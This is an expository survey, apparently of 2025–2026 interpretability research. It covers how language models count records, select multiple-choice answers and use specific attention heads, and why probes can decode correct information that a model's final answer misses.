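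Even with an R² of 0.91, the regression's estimate of the running count is typically off by about 0.73 records. The passages had 1 to 10 records, which gives the running count a variance of 6. The regression leaves 9% of that unexplained, or 0.54, and the square root of 0.54 is about 0.73. If the errors follow a bell curve, rounding the estimate to the nearest whole number gives the right count only about half the time. The researchers also tried a classifier that matches each state to the nearest of ten average states, one for each running count. It was right 46% of the time in Qwen3-8B and 40% in Gemma.

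The probe may also be detecting position instead of a count, because the running count rises as the text goes on. When the researchers removed the explanation of the task that came before the passage, the average states for different running counts kept almost exactly the same arrangement. So the pattern appears even when the model reads the passage without having been told to count.

To test whether the models use the decodable count, the researchers added a vector along a fitted count direction to the states at the last record. Pushing upwards should change an answer of 3 to 4, and pushing downwards should change it to 2. They tried this at every layer, on ten passages with three records that each model had counted correctly. Gemma's answer never changed. With an upward push, Qwen3-8B's answer changed seven times at layers 19 and 21, but six of those changes were from 3 to 2. Random directions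 also made Qwen3-8B undercount.

This small test changed only one record. If the answer depends on reading all the records together, changing the last one may have little effect. The patching result is consistent with this, since the error hardly changed when the researchers restored only the last token of each record, where the probe reads the running count.

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, had six open-weight models count long strings of identical items. When they shifted the count decodable at the final token, the answer stayed the same at nearly every layer they tried. Shifting it at every item's position from the middle layers onward changed the answer in three of the six models, by 0.2 to 0.5 for each unit of shift.

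Other researchers have had more success changing a model's count. In *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2026), Hasani, Izadi and colleagues found that models given a list of repeated items keep an internal count, stored mainly at the last item. They could transfer this count to another context. Their work prompted Shan and colleagues' steering test. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) reports that steering along a probe's count direction improved counting in a small model that reads images. So the failure of steering in long passages doesn't mean that models never use such a direction.

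A separate task suggests that the model can make little use of the running count in these passages. Shan and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for the city and score in a particular record, such as the seventh of ten. A usable running count should let a head find that record directly. The model answered correctly 13% of the time, compared with 10% for picking one of the ten at random. When it wrote out its reasoning, it was right 97.7% of the time.

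### Targeted retrieval: one record at a time

Models that reason before answering usually write out a list of the records. At each step, the model has to find only the next record, and some heads attend mainly to that one. Shan and colleagues call this targeted retrieval. They score each head by how much attention it gives to the next record at the token just before the model names it, averaged over the list. In one example from Qwen3-8B, about 90% of the attention that a head in layer 25 gave to records went to the next one.

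The researchers ablated the top targeted heads just before the last record in the list and kept them switched off while the model finished. Ablating 128 heads in Qwen3-8B raised the rate at which the model failed to name the next record by 60 percentage points, compared with 10 points for random heads from the same layers. Ablating six heads in Gemma raised it by 80 points, compared with 6.7 for random heads.

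Neither model gave a correct final count in any of the ten trials. Ablating random heads also raised the failure rate for the final count by 37 points in Qwen3-8B and 57 in Gemma, so part of the damage to counting wasn't specific to targeted retrieval.

The models differed greatly in how many heads they needed. With a single head in layer 30 removed, Gemma named the next record correctly in only 1 of 10 trials and gave the correct final count in only 1 of 10. Qwen3-8B still named the next record in at least 9 of 10 trials without its top 64 heads, but it got every final count wrong. Only one record was left to list in these trials, so those 64 heads must also matter for something after the lookup, perhaps recognising that the list is complete or reading the total from it.

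The benefit doesn't depend on a reasoning mode. The researchers switched that mode off and told the models to list the records as unnumbered bullet points, then give the total. Qwen3-8B produced a perfect list and total for 297 of 300 passages, and Gemma did so for 229.

### Keeping the place in a list

To list every record once, the model has to keep track of how far it has got. Shan and colleagues call the intermediate states that hold this information "counter states". They found that in Qwen3-8B, the nearest-average classifier read the running count correctly for 98% of the items in the written list, compared with 46% of the original records when the model answered directly.

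The 98% comes from favourable cases. The researchers selected 30 passages of ten records each for which the model wrote a complete, correct list numbered from 1 to 10. A state that follows the written number "7" almost certainly contains a 7. Across all the lists they could analyse, the figure was 59% for Qwen3-8B and 72% for Gemma, still higher than the 46% and 40% for records in the passage. For unnumbered lists of ten records, it was 70% for Qwen3-8B and 48% for Gemma.

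The researchers next used unnumbered lists to test whether the model relies on these states to track its place. Suppose the model has just written the fifth record. The researchers overwrite that record's states with those of the sixth. If the model relies on these states, it should then write the seventh record instead of the sixth.

Qwen3-8B made the jump in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30. When the researchers patched in the item's own states as a control, the models jumped in 0 and 2 trials, respectively. After a successful jump, the models continued in order without another patch, naming the following record correctly in 24 of 24 and 20 of 21 cases. Patching in an earlier item's states usually made the model repeat a record it had just listed.

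The copied states evidently mark a place in the list, but they may not contain a number. They also hold the name of a city, so an attention head could find that city in the passage and move on to the next record, much as an induction head finds the token that followed an earlier match. Copying only the last token of an item worked less well than copying the whole item. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that the states carry both progress and content, and that they haven't identified the circuit that updates the count. A cleaner test would copy states from a passage whose cities don't appear in the target text.

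### Reading the total from the list

Once the list is complete, the model no longer needs the original records. Shan and colleagues kept the written reasoning fixed and zeroed the states at all the original records. Accuracy stayed at 97% for Qwen3-8B and 70% for Gemma. When they erased the states of the written reasoning instead, accuracy fell to 1% and 15%.

So in this last step, the model reads the answer from a short list near the end instead of from records thousands of tokens back. Many of the lists were numbered, so the last number may have given the total. When the lists used unnumbered bullet points, the original records still made some difference. Erasing the records reduced Qwen3-8B's correct answers from 100 to 91 out of 100 and Gemma's from 79 to 62. Erasing the list instead reduced them to 12 and 30.

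The written list also makes the model's representation of the final count depend less on what it is counting. The researchers trained classifiers to read the total from the answer position in passages about cities, then applied them to passages about flowers. The classifiers' accuracy fell by 17 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and 15 in Gemma when the models answered directly, but by only 2 points in Qwen3-8B and not at all in Gemma when they reasoned in writing first.

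### How small errors add up

Listing records one at a time creates many chances to make a mistake. If the model fails at each record with probability γ, and the failures are independent, the probability of a correct count is

P(correct) = (1 − γ)^N

With γ = 0.02, this is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, for 10 records, and 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, for 20.

| Chance of failure per record | 10 records | 20 records |
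|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95% | 90% |
| 2% | 82% | 67% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% |

So if longer passages make each lookup slightly less reliable, accuracy falls much more for long lists. Shan and colleagues added to the formula a chance of failure that doesn't depend on the count, then fitted it to the median accuracies. Its predictions were off by about 3.6 percentage points for counts they had left out of the fit.

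They used a different formula for direct answers, in which the model estimates the count with random noise that grows in proportion to N and rounds to the nearest whole number. This gives

P(correct) = 2Φ(1/(2Nσ)) − 1

where σ is the noise for a single record and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It fits less well, with errors of about 15 points. If we choose σ to match the observed 30% at 10 records in the shortest passages, the formula gives 80% at 3 records and 15% at 20, but the observed values are 100% and 0%. Direct counting works almost perfectly for small numbers and then fails faster than this formula predicts.

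The formula for written reasoning assumes that errors never cancel, but a model that misses one record and lists another twice would still give the right total. The researchers inferred γ from final answers, so γ includes failures unrelated to retrieval, such as running out of output tokens. They fitted five versions of the formula to passages of up to 20,000 tokens. At 25,000 to 100,000 tokens, even the best version's predictions of accuracy were off by 44 points for Qwen3-32B and 18 for Gemma 4 31B.

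### Training small models from scratch

Shan and colleagues also trained two small transformers, each with four layers and about 12.7 million parameters, to see whether ordinary training is enough to produce the two kinds of retrieval. Each model received 256 shuffled text characters from Shakespeare and had to count how many belonged to a set of three. They trained one model to answer directly and the other to write out the matching characters in order, without numbers, before giving the total.

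The model that listed the characters reached 95% accuracy, while the model that answered directly levelled off at 21%. The direct model developed broad retrieval heads in its first layer, and the listing model developed targeted retrieval heads in its last layer. Erasing the list reduced accuracy from 95% to 59%, while erasing the matching characters in the input had no effect on the final answer. So neither the targeted heads nor the reliance on the list requires reinforcement learning or large-scale training.

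The running count was much less clear than in the large models. The classifier could read it from the list items only 15% to 34% of the time, depending on the layer, although it read the final total correctly 99% of the time. When the researchers moved the states of one item to another, the model continued from the new place in 45% of cases, but random changes of the same size also produced that result in 29%. A model can apparently count well from a list without a clear internal counter at every step. Each model was trained only once, so the exact figures could vary.

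### When the items have no names

Written lists work well for these records because each record names a different city, which the model can write down and find again. If the items are identical, the model can't use a note such as "five so far" to find where in the text it stopped.

Dai and Fan measured how many identical items a model can count before most of its answers are wrong. The median limit across 296 measurements of 205 models was 50 items, and the highest was 627. In 77 models that could run with or without reasoning, reasoning did not change the median limit, although the models typically used 224 times as many output tokens. Reasoning did help 12 of 13 such models track objects through a series of written swaps, and the median increase in the length they could handle was 4.6-fold.

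Dividing a list into groups can help a model count the items if the model also writes a count for each group. Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, gave models lists of repeated words. On lists of 11 to 20 words, Qwen2.5-7B was correct 38% of the time when it replied directly and 45% when it wrote intermediate steps. Accuracy rose to 95% when the researchers separated the list into small groups with vertical bars and the model wrote a count for each group before adding them. Without written steps, the bars lowered accuracy from 38% to 20%.

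In that model, information about each group's size collects at the group's last word and comma. Heads in layers 19 to 23 move this information to the group's written count, and later use the written counts to produce the total. Each group is small enough for the model to count internally, so the model avoids the large numbers at which direct counting fails.

Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, found that writing down counts also helps models weigh evidence more evenly. They showed seven models a series of letters, one per conversation turn, and asked which of two letters had appeared more often. Direct answers depended too heavily on the last few letters. When the models reasoned in writing first, every letter had nearly the same influence on the answer, even though the attention heads they measured still attended mainly to the first and last letters when the model answered.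 In the examples they inspected, the model had already gone back through the letters and written down counts. It then directed part of its attention to those counts when it answered.

A model can miscount a short list because it fails to output an accurate count that it already has, whereas in Shan and colleagues' long passages the count is already blurred before the model answers. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, asked seven models to count lists of 3 to 15 words. When the models were wrong, a probe could recover the exact count from the answer position 85% to 96% of the time. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, traced such errors in three small models to late feed-forward blocks that write a wrong number. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*,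 found that the directions encoding a count are almost perpendicular to the unembedding vectors for digits.

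## Choosing between listed answers, and heads that do several jobs

A multiple-choice question lists the candidate answers, so researchers can follow each one's score through the layers. The model has to choose an option and then output the letter that goes with it, so the task also involves binding. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) used activation patching and the logit lens in *Answer, Assemble, Ace* to find where in the model the letter comes from.

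### Where the letter comes from

One of their tasks tests little more than matching options to letters. The model reads that corn is yellow, then has to choose corn's colour from four options labelled A to D. They also used two standard benchmarks. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a text, and MMLU consists of exam questions from 57 subjects.

The patching experiment used versions of each question that differed only in the position of the correct option. It copied the state at the answer position from one version into another, such as from the version with answer B into the version with answer A, one layer at a time. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, copying the state at any layer before 24 left the answer at A, while copying it at layer 24 or later changed the answer to B. A single attention head in layer 24 caused most of this effect. The same layer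 was decisive on HellaSwag, although those questions were much harder for the model.

The lens shows the letter slightly later, with the correct letter's score rising most at layers 26 and 29. So for a couple of layers, the state already determines the answer in a form that the lens doesn't detect. Attention heads also produce most of the later increase in the correct letter's score. In each layer, only one to four of the 32 heads write much about the letters. The feed-forward networks raise all four letters' scores by about the same amount, which doesn't help the model choose between them.

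The lens can also show candidates that aren't among the options. When the researchers labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, Olmo's middle-to-late layers gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, then switched abruptly to the letters in the prompt at layer 29. Qwen 2.5 1.5B made the same switch at layer 23 of 28. In another test on Olmo, the researchers kept the correct option in the same place but changed its label from a letter to a number, and patching took effect only at layer 29. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 encodes the option's place in the list and layer 29 encodes its label. If so, an early "A" in the lens may partly mean "first option".

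### The winning option before the winning letter

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found more evidence for these two steps by looking at earlier tokens. They trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using school science questions. At the line break after the last option, a probe on the middle layers could identify the winning option. When they shuffled the letters but left the options in the same order, the probe could still identify the winning option's place in the list, but no longer its letter. Probes could read the letter only in late layers, at the tokens just before the answer.

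A probe can decode the winner's identity from the state at the last line break, but changing it there hardly affected the output. Wong and colleagues replaced only the part of the state that the probe reads with the corresponding part from a run with a different answer. Making the same replacement at the opening bracket just before the answer strongly affected the output.

Marks stored at the individual options had more influence. A second probe predicted, at the line break after each option, whether that option was right. In Llama, swapping this single score between the right option and a wrong one raised the logit of the wrong option's letter by 75% to 87% of the difference between a run in which that option was wrong and one in which it was right. In Qwen3-8B, the figure was 38% to 45%. The models may therefore choose by comparing these marks rather than by reading a summary at the end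 of the list. But the two interventions changed different numbers of directions in the state, so their effects are only roughly comparable.

### Why a head reads the right option

Patching can show that a head moved the answer, but not why the head attended to that option rather than another. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic developed a method for explaining why a head attends where it does and applied it to the company's Claude Haiku 3.5.

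They describe each intermediate state as a sum of features. A feature is a direction in the residual stream that a separate network has learned to detect, and researchers give it a label, such as "correct answer", based on the texts in which it is active. Suppose the state at the position where a head is writing is approximately Σ a_f v_f, and the state at a position it can read is approximately Σ b_g v_g. Each v is a feature's direction, and a and b are the strengths of the features at the two positions. Substituting these sums into the attention score gives

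score ≈ Σ_f Σ_g a_f b_g · v_fᵀ(QᵀK)v_g / √d

plus terms for a constant bias and for whatever the features fail to capture. Every term in the sum belongs to one pair of features, so researchers can list the pairs that contributed most. They call these contributions QK attributions. For what the head writes, they use much the same product as LOCOS does, but with a feature's direction in place of the answer token's unembedding vector.

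One prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Some heads at the answer position attend to the tokens of option B because a "correct answer" feature is active on those tokens. Part of this attention comes from the constant bias, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any text. Another part comes from a feature at the answer position that indicates an upcoming multiple-choice answer.

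As an invented example, suppose the bias adds 2 to the score of a token marked as correct and the multiple-choice feature adds another 4. If 100 other tokens score 0, the marked token gets e⁶/(e⁶ + 100), or 80% of the attention. Without the multiple-choice feature, it gets e²/(e² + 100), or 7%.

To test whether the mark matters, Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" feature on option B and strengthened it on A or C, which changed the model's answer. They couldn't fully trace how the model decides that 1945 is correct, because much of the input to that step came from the part of the states that the features don't capture.

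Other heads compare a statement with the facts. When Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend from "yellow" to "banana" because the two match, and others attend when the colour is wrong. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads also help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. The researchers found no clear evidence in either case that the model first works out the answer and then compares it with the one in the question.

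### When the question comes after the options

A model can mark an option as correct while reading it only if it already knows the question. The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* points out that this isn't always enough or even possible, because the question may come last, or whether an option is right may depend on a later one, as when choosing which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct still answered 91.8% of a set of science questions correctly with the question last, compared with 98.6% with the question first.

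The post also reports that in three Llama 3 models, nearly the same heads contributed directly to the answer in both orders, and concludes that "correct answer" features can't be the main mechanism. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker, because a head that fetches the letter of the chosen option can do so regardless of how the model chose it, and the choice may happen in earlier heads that the analysis doesn't count. The post acknowledges both possibilities.

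Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, intervened on this earlier step and found that the order does change the mechanism. When the question comes last, certain heads in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model hold a criterion such as "is this a fruit?" in their queries and compare it with the items. When the researchers copied these queries from a prompt asking for a fruit into one asking for a vehicle, the model chose the fruit in the new list. Such transfers worked 86% of the time.

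With the question first, transferring the queries had almost no effect. The model had apparently already evaluated each item while reading it and stored the result in that item's state. To test this, Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced the items' states with states from runs with other questions, chosen so that only one item had been a right answer in its original run. The model consistently chose that item, even though it was wrong for the current question. With the question last, the same replacement had little influence. Models can therefore use stored "correct answer" marks when the question comes first and compare the options later when it comes last.

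### HeadVis: heads in ordinary text

All these experiments used prompts built for one task. Kamath and colleagues named heads for their role in a particular prompt, and warned that they didn't expect the heads to play only that role elsewhere. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) followed up with a tool for inspecting the heads of Claude Haiku 3.5 over a broad sample of text.

A user can sort heads by measures such as how often they behave like induction heads, then open one to see the passages where it attends most strongly. The tool lists the tokens the head most often reads from and attends to, and plots the head's queries, keys and outputs. For any pair of tokens, the tool can also show which features made the head attend and which features the head wrote as a result.

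In one passage of verse, for example, a head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The attention map alone doesn't explain why, but the attributions show that a feature for an "ee" sound at the end of a line matches a feature for a line break after such a sound. The head then copies the line break as an ordinary induction head would, except that it matches sounds instead of identical tokens.

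Anthropic released part of the code with the paper. By June 2026, the interpretability site Neuronpedia had used that code to publish pages on more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, according to *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026).

### One head with three behaviours

In earlier work on how Haiku determines where to break a line of text, Anthropic researchers found an early head that attends from one line break to the previous one to help compute the line's width. HeadVis shows that the same head also attends between the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and between the pieces of a long word, such as "interpret" and "ability".

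To check whether these were three versions of one operation, Luger and colleagues plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which they vary most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots, which suggests that the head treats them differently. A stronger test, which nobody has done yet, would replace the head with three simpler ones and check that together they reproduce its output.

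When the researchers tried different years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the example passages nor the feature attributions had revealed this limit.

Such a head also complicates ablation. If a researcher removed it to study line breaks, the model might get worse at handling years and long words too, and a test that covered only line breaks would miss that damage.

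### The answer-selection head

Luger and colleagues then returned to a head that Kamath and colleagues had linked to multiple-choice answers. None of the passages where it was most active contained a multiple-choice question. Its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud, so they showed no sign of separate behaviours like those of the line-width head.

In all the examples examined, the head copied content stored at the token it attended to, but the features that determined where it attended varied. In a multiple-choice question, it matched the "correct answer" mark. In other texts, it used different features to find the label in a sentiment-classification task or to follow a dialogue between two speakers. Each time, the earlier text contained something that the model had marked as relevant and was about to mention again.

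The features involved are nearly perpendicular directions in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps many of them to similar directions, so one query can match several kinds of relevance. This is some evidence that the head performs a single general operation, finding the entity the model is about to mention. By comparison, the features closest to a year feature in the line-width head were all about years.

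The researchers' best guess is that the head has one job, but they are not fully convinced because they looked at only a handful of examples, and "relevant content" is vague enough to fit many things. A more precise description would let them check every passage for exceptions.

### A head that avoids matching places

Another head in the middle layers attends mostly between names of places, people and teams. In one sentence, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi instead of Modrić, although only Modrić had played for Real Madrid. In a list of countries, it attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only one listed that is outside Europe.

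To test this pattern, Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to a country, although one of them was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other four. If the cities' locations had no effect on attention, this would happen about 20% of the time.

The head's matrices help explain the result. In the residual stream, the states for a country and its cities have an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head turns the country into a query and the cities into keys, the average is −0.47, compared with 0.01 for cities in other countries. A country's own cities therefore get lower attention scores than cities in other countries.

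In ordinary text the pattern was much harder to see. One passage about a trip to Zambia briefly mentions Ivory Coast, and at "Ivory" the head gave 0.87 of its attention to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The state at "a" contained a feature for Zambia, which an earlier head had copied from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell to 0.08. With 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27, so the match with Zambia clearly matters but doesn't fully explain the original 0.87.

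As in the treasurer example, the word at the position doesn't show what the head reads there. The head is also only partly explained, since some of its strongest examples contain no places, and in others it attends between places in the same region.

### Obstacles to breaking attention into parts

Researchers can train a replacement for a feed-forward network, with units that are easier to interpret than the original neurons. Luger and colleagues want to do the same for attention, and they describe four obstacles.

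Nobody knows what the right units look like, so researchers study whole heads. HeadVis explains one pair of positions at a time, but the softmax makes all positions compete. A head could follow the rule "read A if it is there, otherwise B" just by scoring A higher, and no single pair would reveal that rule. Luger and colleagues also note that heads which often read over long distances have received less study, so we can learn little from their examples about how attention works across a long document.

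Another obstacle is that one head can do unrelated jobs without help from other heads. A neuron in a feed-forward network writes along a single direction, so if it has two meanings, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart. A head can write in many directions, so the line-width head could put information about years in one direction and information about line breaks in another.

Conversely, several heads may share a job that is hard to recognise in any one of them. Researchers call this attention superposition. Luger and colleagues suspect that it happens but know of no confirmed example in a real language model.

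Even a single job may need many dimensions to describe. Luger and colleagues think two to six may be enough for most jobs, but that some may need nearly as many as the head's query and key vectors have. Existing methods for decomposing attention use a single direction to describe what each unit writes, so they split an operation such as copying into many units, although it may be better understood as one.

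### Testing a head's name

*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) criticizes how researchers usually name heads. It objects that they choose a task, find the heads that matter for it and name them accordingly, which produces a list of separate types and hides how the types are related. Retrieval heads were named this way, from copying tests.

HeadVis supports part of this criticism, although it covers too few heads, all hand-picked, to show how often names mislead. Its examples show that names can mislead in different ways. The name "line width" leaves out two unrelated behaviours of the same head, while "answer selection" describes one use of what may be a single, broader operation.

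Researchers can make a head's name more informative by testing which tasks it applies to. Sen Sharma and colleagues identified their filter heads with questions about types of object. Transferring the heads' queries also worked 84% of the time for professions and 50% for nationalities, but only 4% for rhymes. Disabling the heads that mattered for multiple-choice selection cut accuracy from 100% to 0.4% on questions the model had answered correctly. Disabling the corresponding heads for counting left accuracy at 90%. "Filter head" is therefore a reasonable name for a head that selects items by meaning, but the name doesn't cover every task that seems to require filtering.

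Researchers studying narrow tasks in GPT-2 Small had found "negative heads" that systematically favoured the wrong answer. The broadest test is in *Copy Suppression*, which examined one of these heads on ordinary text from the model's training distribution and found a more general role. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head makes that word less likely. This behaviour accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect. It makes the model's probabilities more accurate overall, although it lowers the probability of the right answer in tasks where that answer repeats an earlier word.

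## When the internal state has the right information and the answer is wrong

In some of the counting experiments, a probe could read the right count from a model's intermediate states even though the model gave a wrong one. Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, reported a similar gap in long prompts and called it "know but don't tell".

The experiments used two tasks from the original work on the "lost in the middle" effect. In one, the model is given one member of a pair and has to find the other, a random 128-bit identifier, in a list of 100 pairs. In the other, it has to answer a question using one of 30 documents. The models were Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and a Gemma model.

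Lu and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each layer. It used the layer's state at the last token of the prompt to predict which of the 100 pairs or 30 documents held the answer. They tested it on pairs and documents outside its training set.

In the list task, the classifier could locate the pair almost perfectly from at least one layer, wherever the pair was in the list. This was true even when the model gave the wrong identifier or responded that the pair was missing. In the document task, the best layer's classifier was also right more often than the model at every position.

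A classifier could locate targets at the start of the prompt from earlier layers than targets in the middle. For targets in the middle, its accuracy also fell after peaking. Lu and colleagues then used prompts with 35 to 50 documents and compared, for each target position, the layer where the classifier was most accurate with the model's own accuracy. The model answered correctly less often at positions where the classifier peaked in a later layer.

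### The location of an answer and the answer itself

A classifier that picks out pair 47 locates the identifier but doesn't output it. The model's task is harder because it must also reproduce all 32 hexadecimal digits of the 128-bit identifier. If a model always found the right pair and copied each digit correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would get 0.99³², or about 72%, of the identifiers completely right.

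In their patching experiments, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found pointers that lead to a word in the text but don't contain the word itself. Lu and colleagues' classifiers may have detected something similar. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a model might locate a document and still fail to turn its content into an answer.

Even when a probe can decode the answer itself from the internal state, the model may answer wrongly for several reasons. The information may reach the answer position too late for the remaining layers to use it, or another candidate may get a higher score. The model's output scores may contain the right answer, but the last step, which turns the scores into a word, may fail to select it. The probe may also do part of the computation by combining information that the model never combined.

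### Correct pairings behind wrong answers

In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) used a task in which the probe has to decode the answer, not its location. The prompt lists eight nouns, each paired with an action word. The model then reads 64 random tokens and is asked which word goes with one of the nouns. The researchers drew new pairs for every prompt, so neither the model nor the probe could have learned them in training.

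The experiment covered 16 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. Two made too few mistakes to study. In the other 14, the probe was right on an average of 32% of the trials that the model got wrong, compared with 12.5% for picking one of the eight words at random. The probe's accuracy on these trials ranged from 8% to 65% across the models, and was above 12.5% in 12 of them.

A probe might beat that baseline by favouring words in certain places, such as the end of the list. To test for this, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept the list the same and asked about each of the eight nouns in turn. A probe that didn't use the question would give the same answer every time and be right once in eight. The probe did better than that in 15 of the 16 models, and in the best model it was right 98% of the time. This test used all trials, not just those the model got wrong.

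They also tested whether they could correct the answers by changing the states. For each action word, they computed the average state at the probe's layer. When the probe and the model disagreed, they added to the state a vector pointing from the average for the model's word towards the average for the probe's word. The vector was half as long as the state. Accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by an average of 17 percentage points. These are the results for four of them.

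| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors fixed using the probe's word | Errors fixed using the correct word | Errors fixed by a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32% | 75% | 67% | 94% | 8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 49% | 76% | 63% | 96% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36% | 47% | 29% | 54% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25% | 29% | 10% | 18% | 2% |

In Pythia and OLMo, the later layers nearly always produced the correct word when the researchers added a strong enough signal for it. Those models therefore had enough layers left to use the information, which counts against the idea that it arrived too late. In DeepSeek-Coder, even adding a signal for the correct word fixed few errors, so the state at that layer seems to have had little control over the answer.

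The added signal was much stronger than a small natural one, so its success doesn't show that the unmodified model relies on the same direction. Ravulapalli and colleagues also found that the output was no less sensitive to changes along that direction on wrong trials than on correct ones, so the later layers hadn't stopped responding to it.

The evidence for late retrieval is mainly Lu and colleagues' correlation, but a document's position in the text could affect both the layer at which a probe can locate it and the accuracy of the answer. Documents in the middle may be harder to use for reasons unrelated to that layer. A more direct test would copy the state from the layer where the location becomes clear into an earlier layer and check whether the extra layers of processing improve the answer.

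In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) report a higher figure for gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. A probe was right on 73% of the trials they studied in which the model answered incorrectly. They did not release the code that generated this result, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison of 14 models.

The probes did much worse when the answer changed during the text. In a test where objects move between boxes, they recovered what the text first stated 54% to 87% of the time, but the current state at most 29% of the time. A probe's success on stated facts therefore doesn't show that the model has kept them up to date.

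### An answer lost at the last step

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a case where a model's internal state held the right answer until almost the end of its computation. They gave Qwen3-0.6B a set of premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid and the others each contained an error, but the model answered "YES" every time.

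A probe on a middle layer ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers then looked at the model's own output, using the difference between two logits:

m = logit(YES) − logit(NO)

The model answers "YES" whenever m is above zero. Ranking the conclusions by m alone put the valid one higher 89% of the time, so most of what the probe found was already in the output scores. But m was positive for every conclusion, so the model answered "YES" to all of them. If valid conclusions scored 4 and invalid ones 2, for example, the model would accept both, although a threshold of 3 would separate them.

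When Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold on some argument structures and tested it on others, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, mainly because they shifted the scores so that zero fell near the middle. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe ranked conclusions less than one percentage point better than m did.

Comparing the probe's ranking with the output's helps locate a failure. If both are good and the answers are bad, the threshold is the likely problem. If only the probe's ranking is good, the information isn't reaching the output. The researchers found a partial case of this when the small model had to work out where an ant ended up after two or three moves on a grid. The probe's ranking was right 70% of the time, and the output's was right 59% of the time. With four to six moves, both were close to chance,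 so there was little information to recover.

Some of the probe's success on the logic task didn't require logic. With the premises removed, a probe still ranked the conclusions correctly 82% of the time, perhaps because a negated sentence often sounds less plausible. The premises mattered much more when the invalid conclusion used the same words as the valid one with their roles swapped. A probe was then right 92% of the time with the premises and 59% without them.

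Ravulapalli and Chadha use a small example to explain why a probe's success on wrong answers can't show that the output step has discarded information. Suppose the correct answer Z is 0 or 1, and the model's final state contains Z exactly. The logit for answer 0 is always 0, and the logit for answer 1 is Z − 2.

| Correct answer | Logit for 0 | Logit for 1 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
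| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The model always answers 0. A probe on its final state finds the correct answer on every trial the model gets wrong, but so does a probe on its logits, because the second logit reveals Z. To test whether information is really lost between the final state and the logits, the researchers trained one classifier on Pythia-1.4B's final state and another on its logits for the 25 possible words. On the trials the model got wrong, the state classifier was right 14% of the time and the logit classifier 18%, so the state had no detectable advantage. The test was small, with 20 training examples per word.

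The form of the question can also affect whether a model gives the right answer. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) used 80 questions about imaginary worlds that contradict common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. In eight models, a probe recovered the text-supported answer at least 97% of the time, while the models' yes-or-no answers were right 35% to 53% of the time. When Qwen2.5-7B had to choose between two directions of cause and effect, labelled A and B, its score rose from 26% to 99%.

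They checked that a probe trained on shuffled labels did much worse, and that the logit lens found almost nothing at the same layer. But a probe trained on one phrasing averaged only 67% accuracy on others, and they acknowledge that what the probe predicts is partly tied to the format of the question. In a stricter test that separates direct causes from correlations, both the probe and the model's yes-or-no answers were always right in Qwen2.5-14B, so the gap between them disappeared.

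The model seems to use the probe's direction for something. Removing that direction from a late layer of Qwen2.5-7B eliminated 96% of the difference between the model's predictions for a question and for its reversed version. But pushing the state along the same direction didn't reliably change the answer.

### Right answers that come second

A model can also rank the right answer near the top and still give a wrong one. In the final version of Pythia-1.4B, the correct word ranked second among the 25 candidates in 22% of the errors that Ravulapalli and Chadha examined. The top-ranked word typically led the correct one by 1.6 logits, which made it about five times as likely. Early in training, the correct word ranked second in only 5% of errors, and the typical lead was 2.9 logits, which made the top-ranked word about 19 times as likely.

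They found something similar when six models had to predict the value of a variable in a Python program. On wrong trials, the value the probe recovered was the model's second choice 29% to 41% of the time. The probe never did better than reading the model's own logits.

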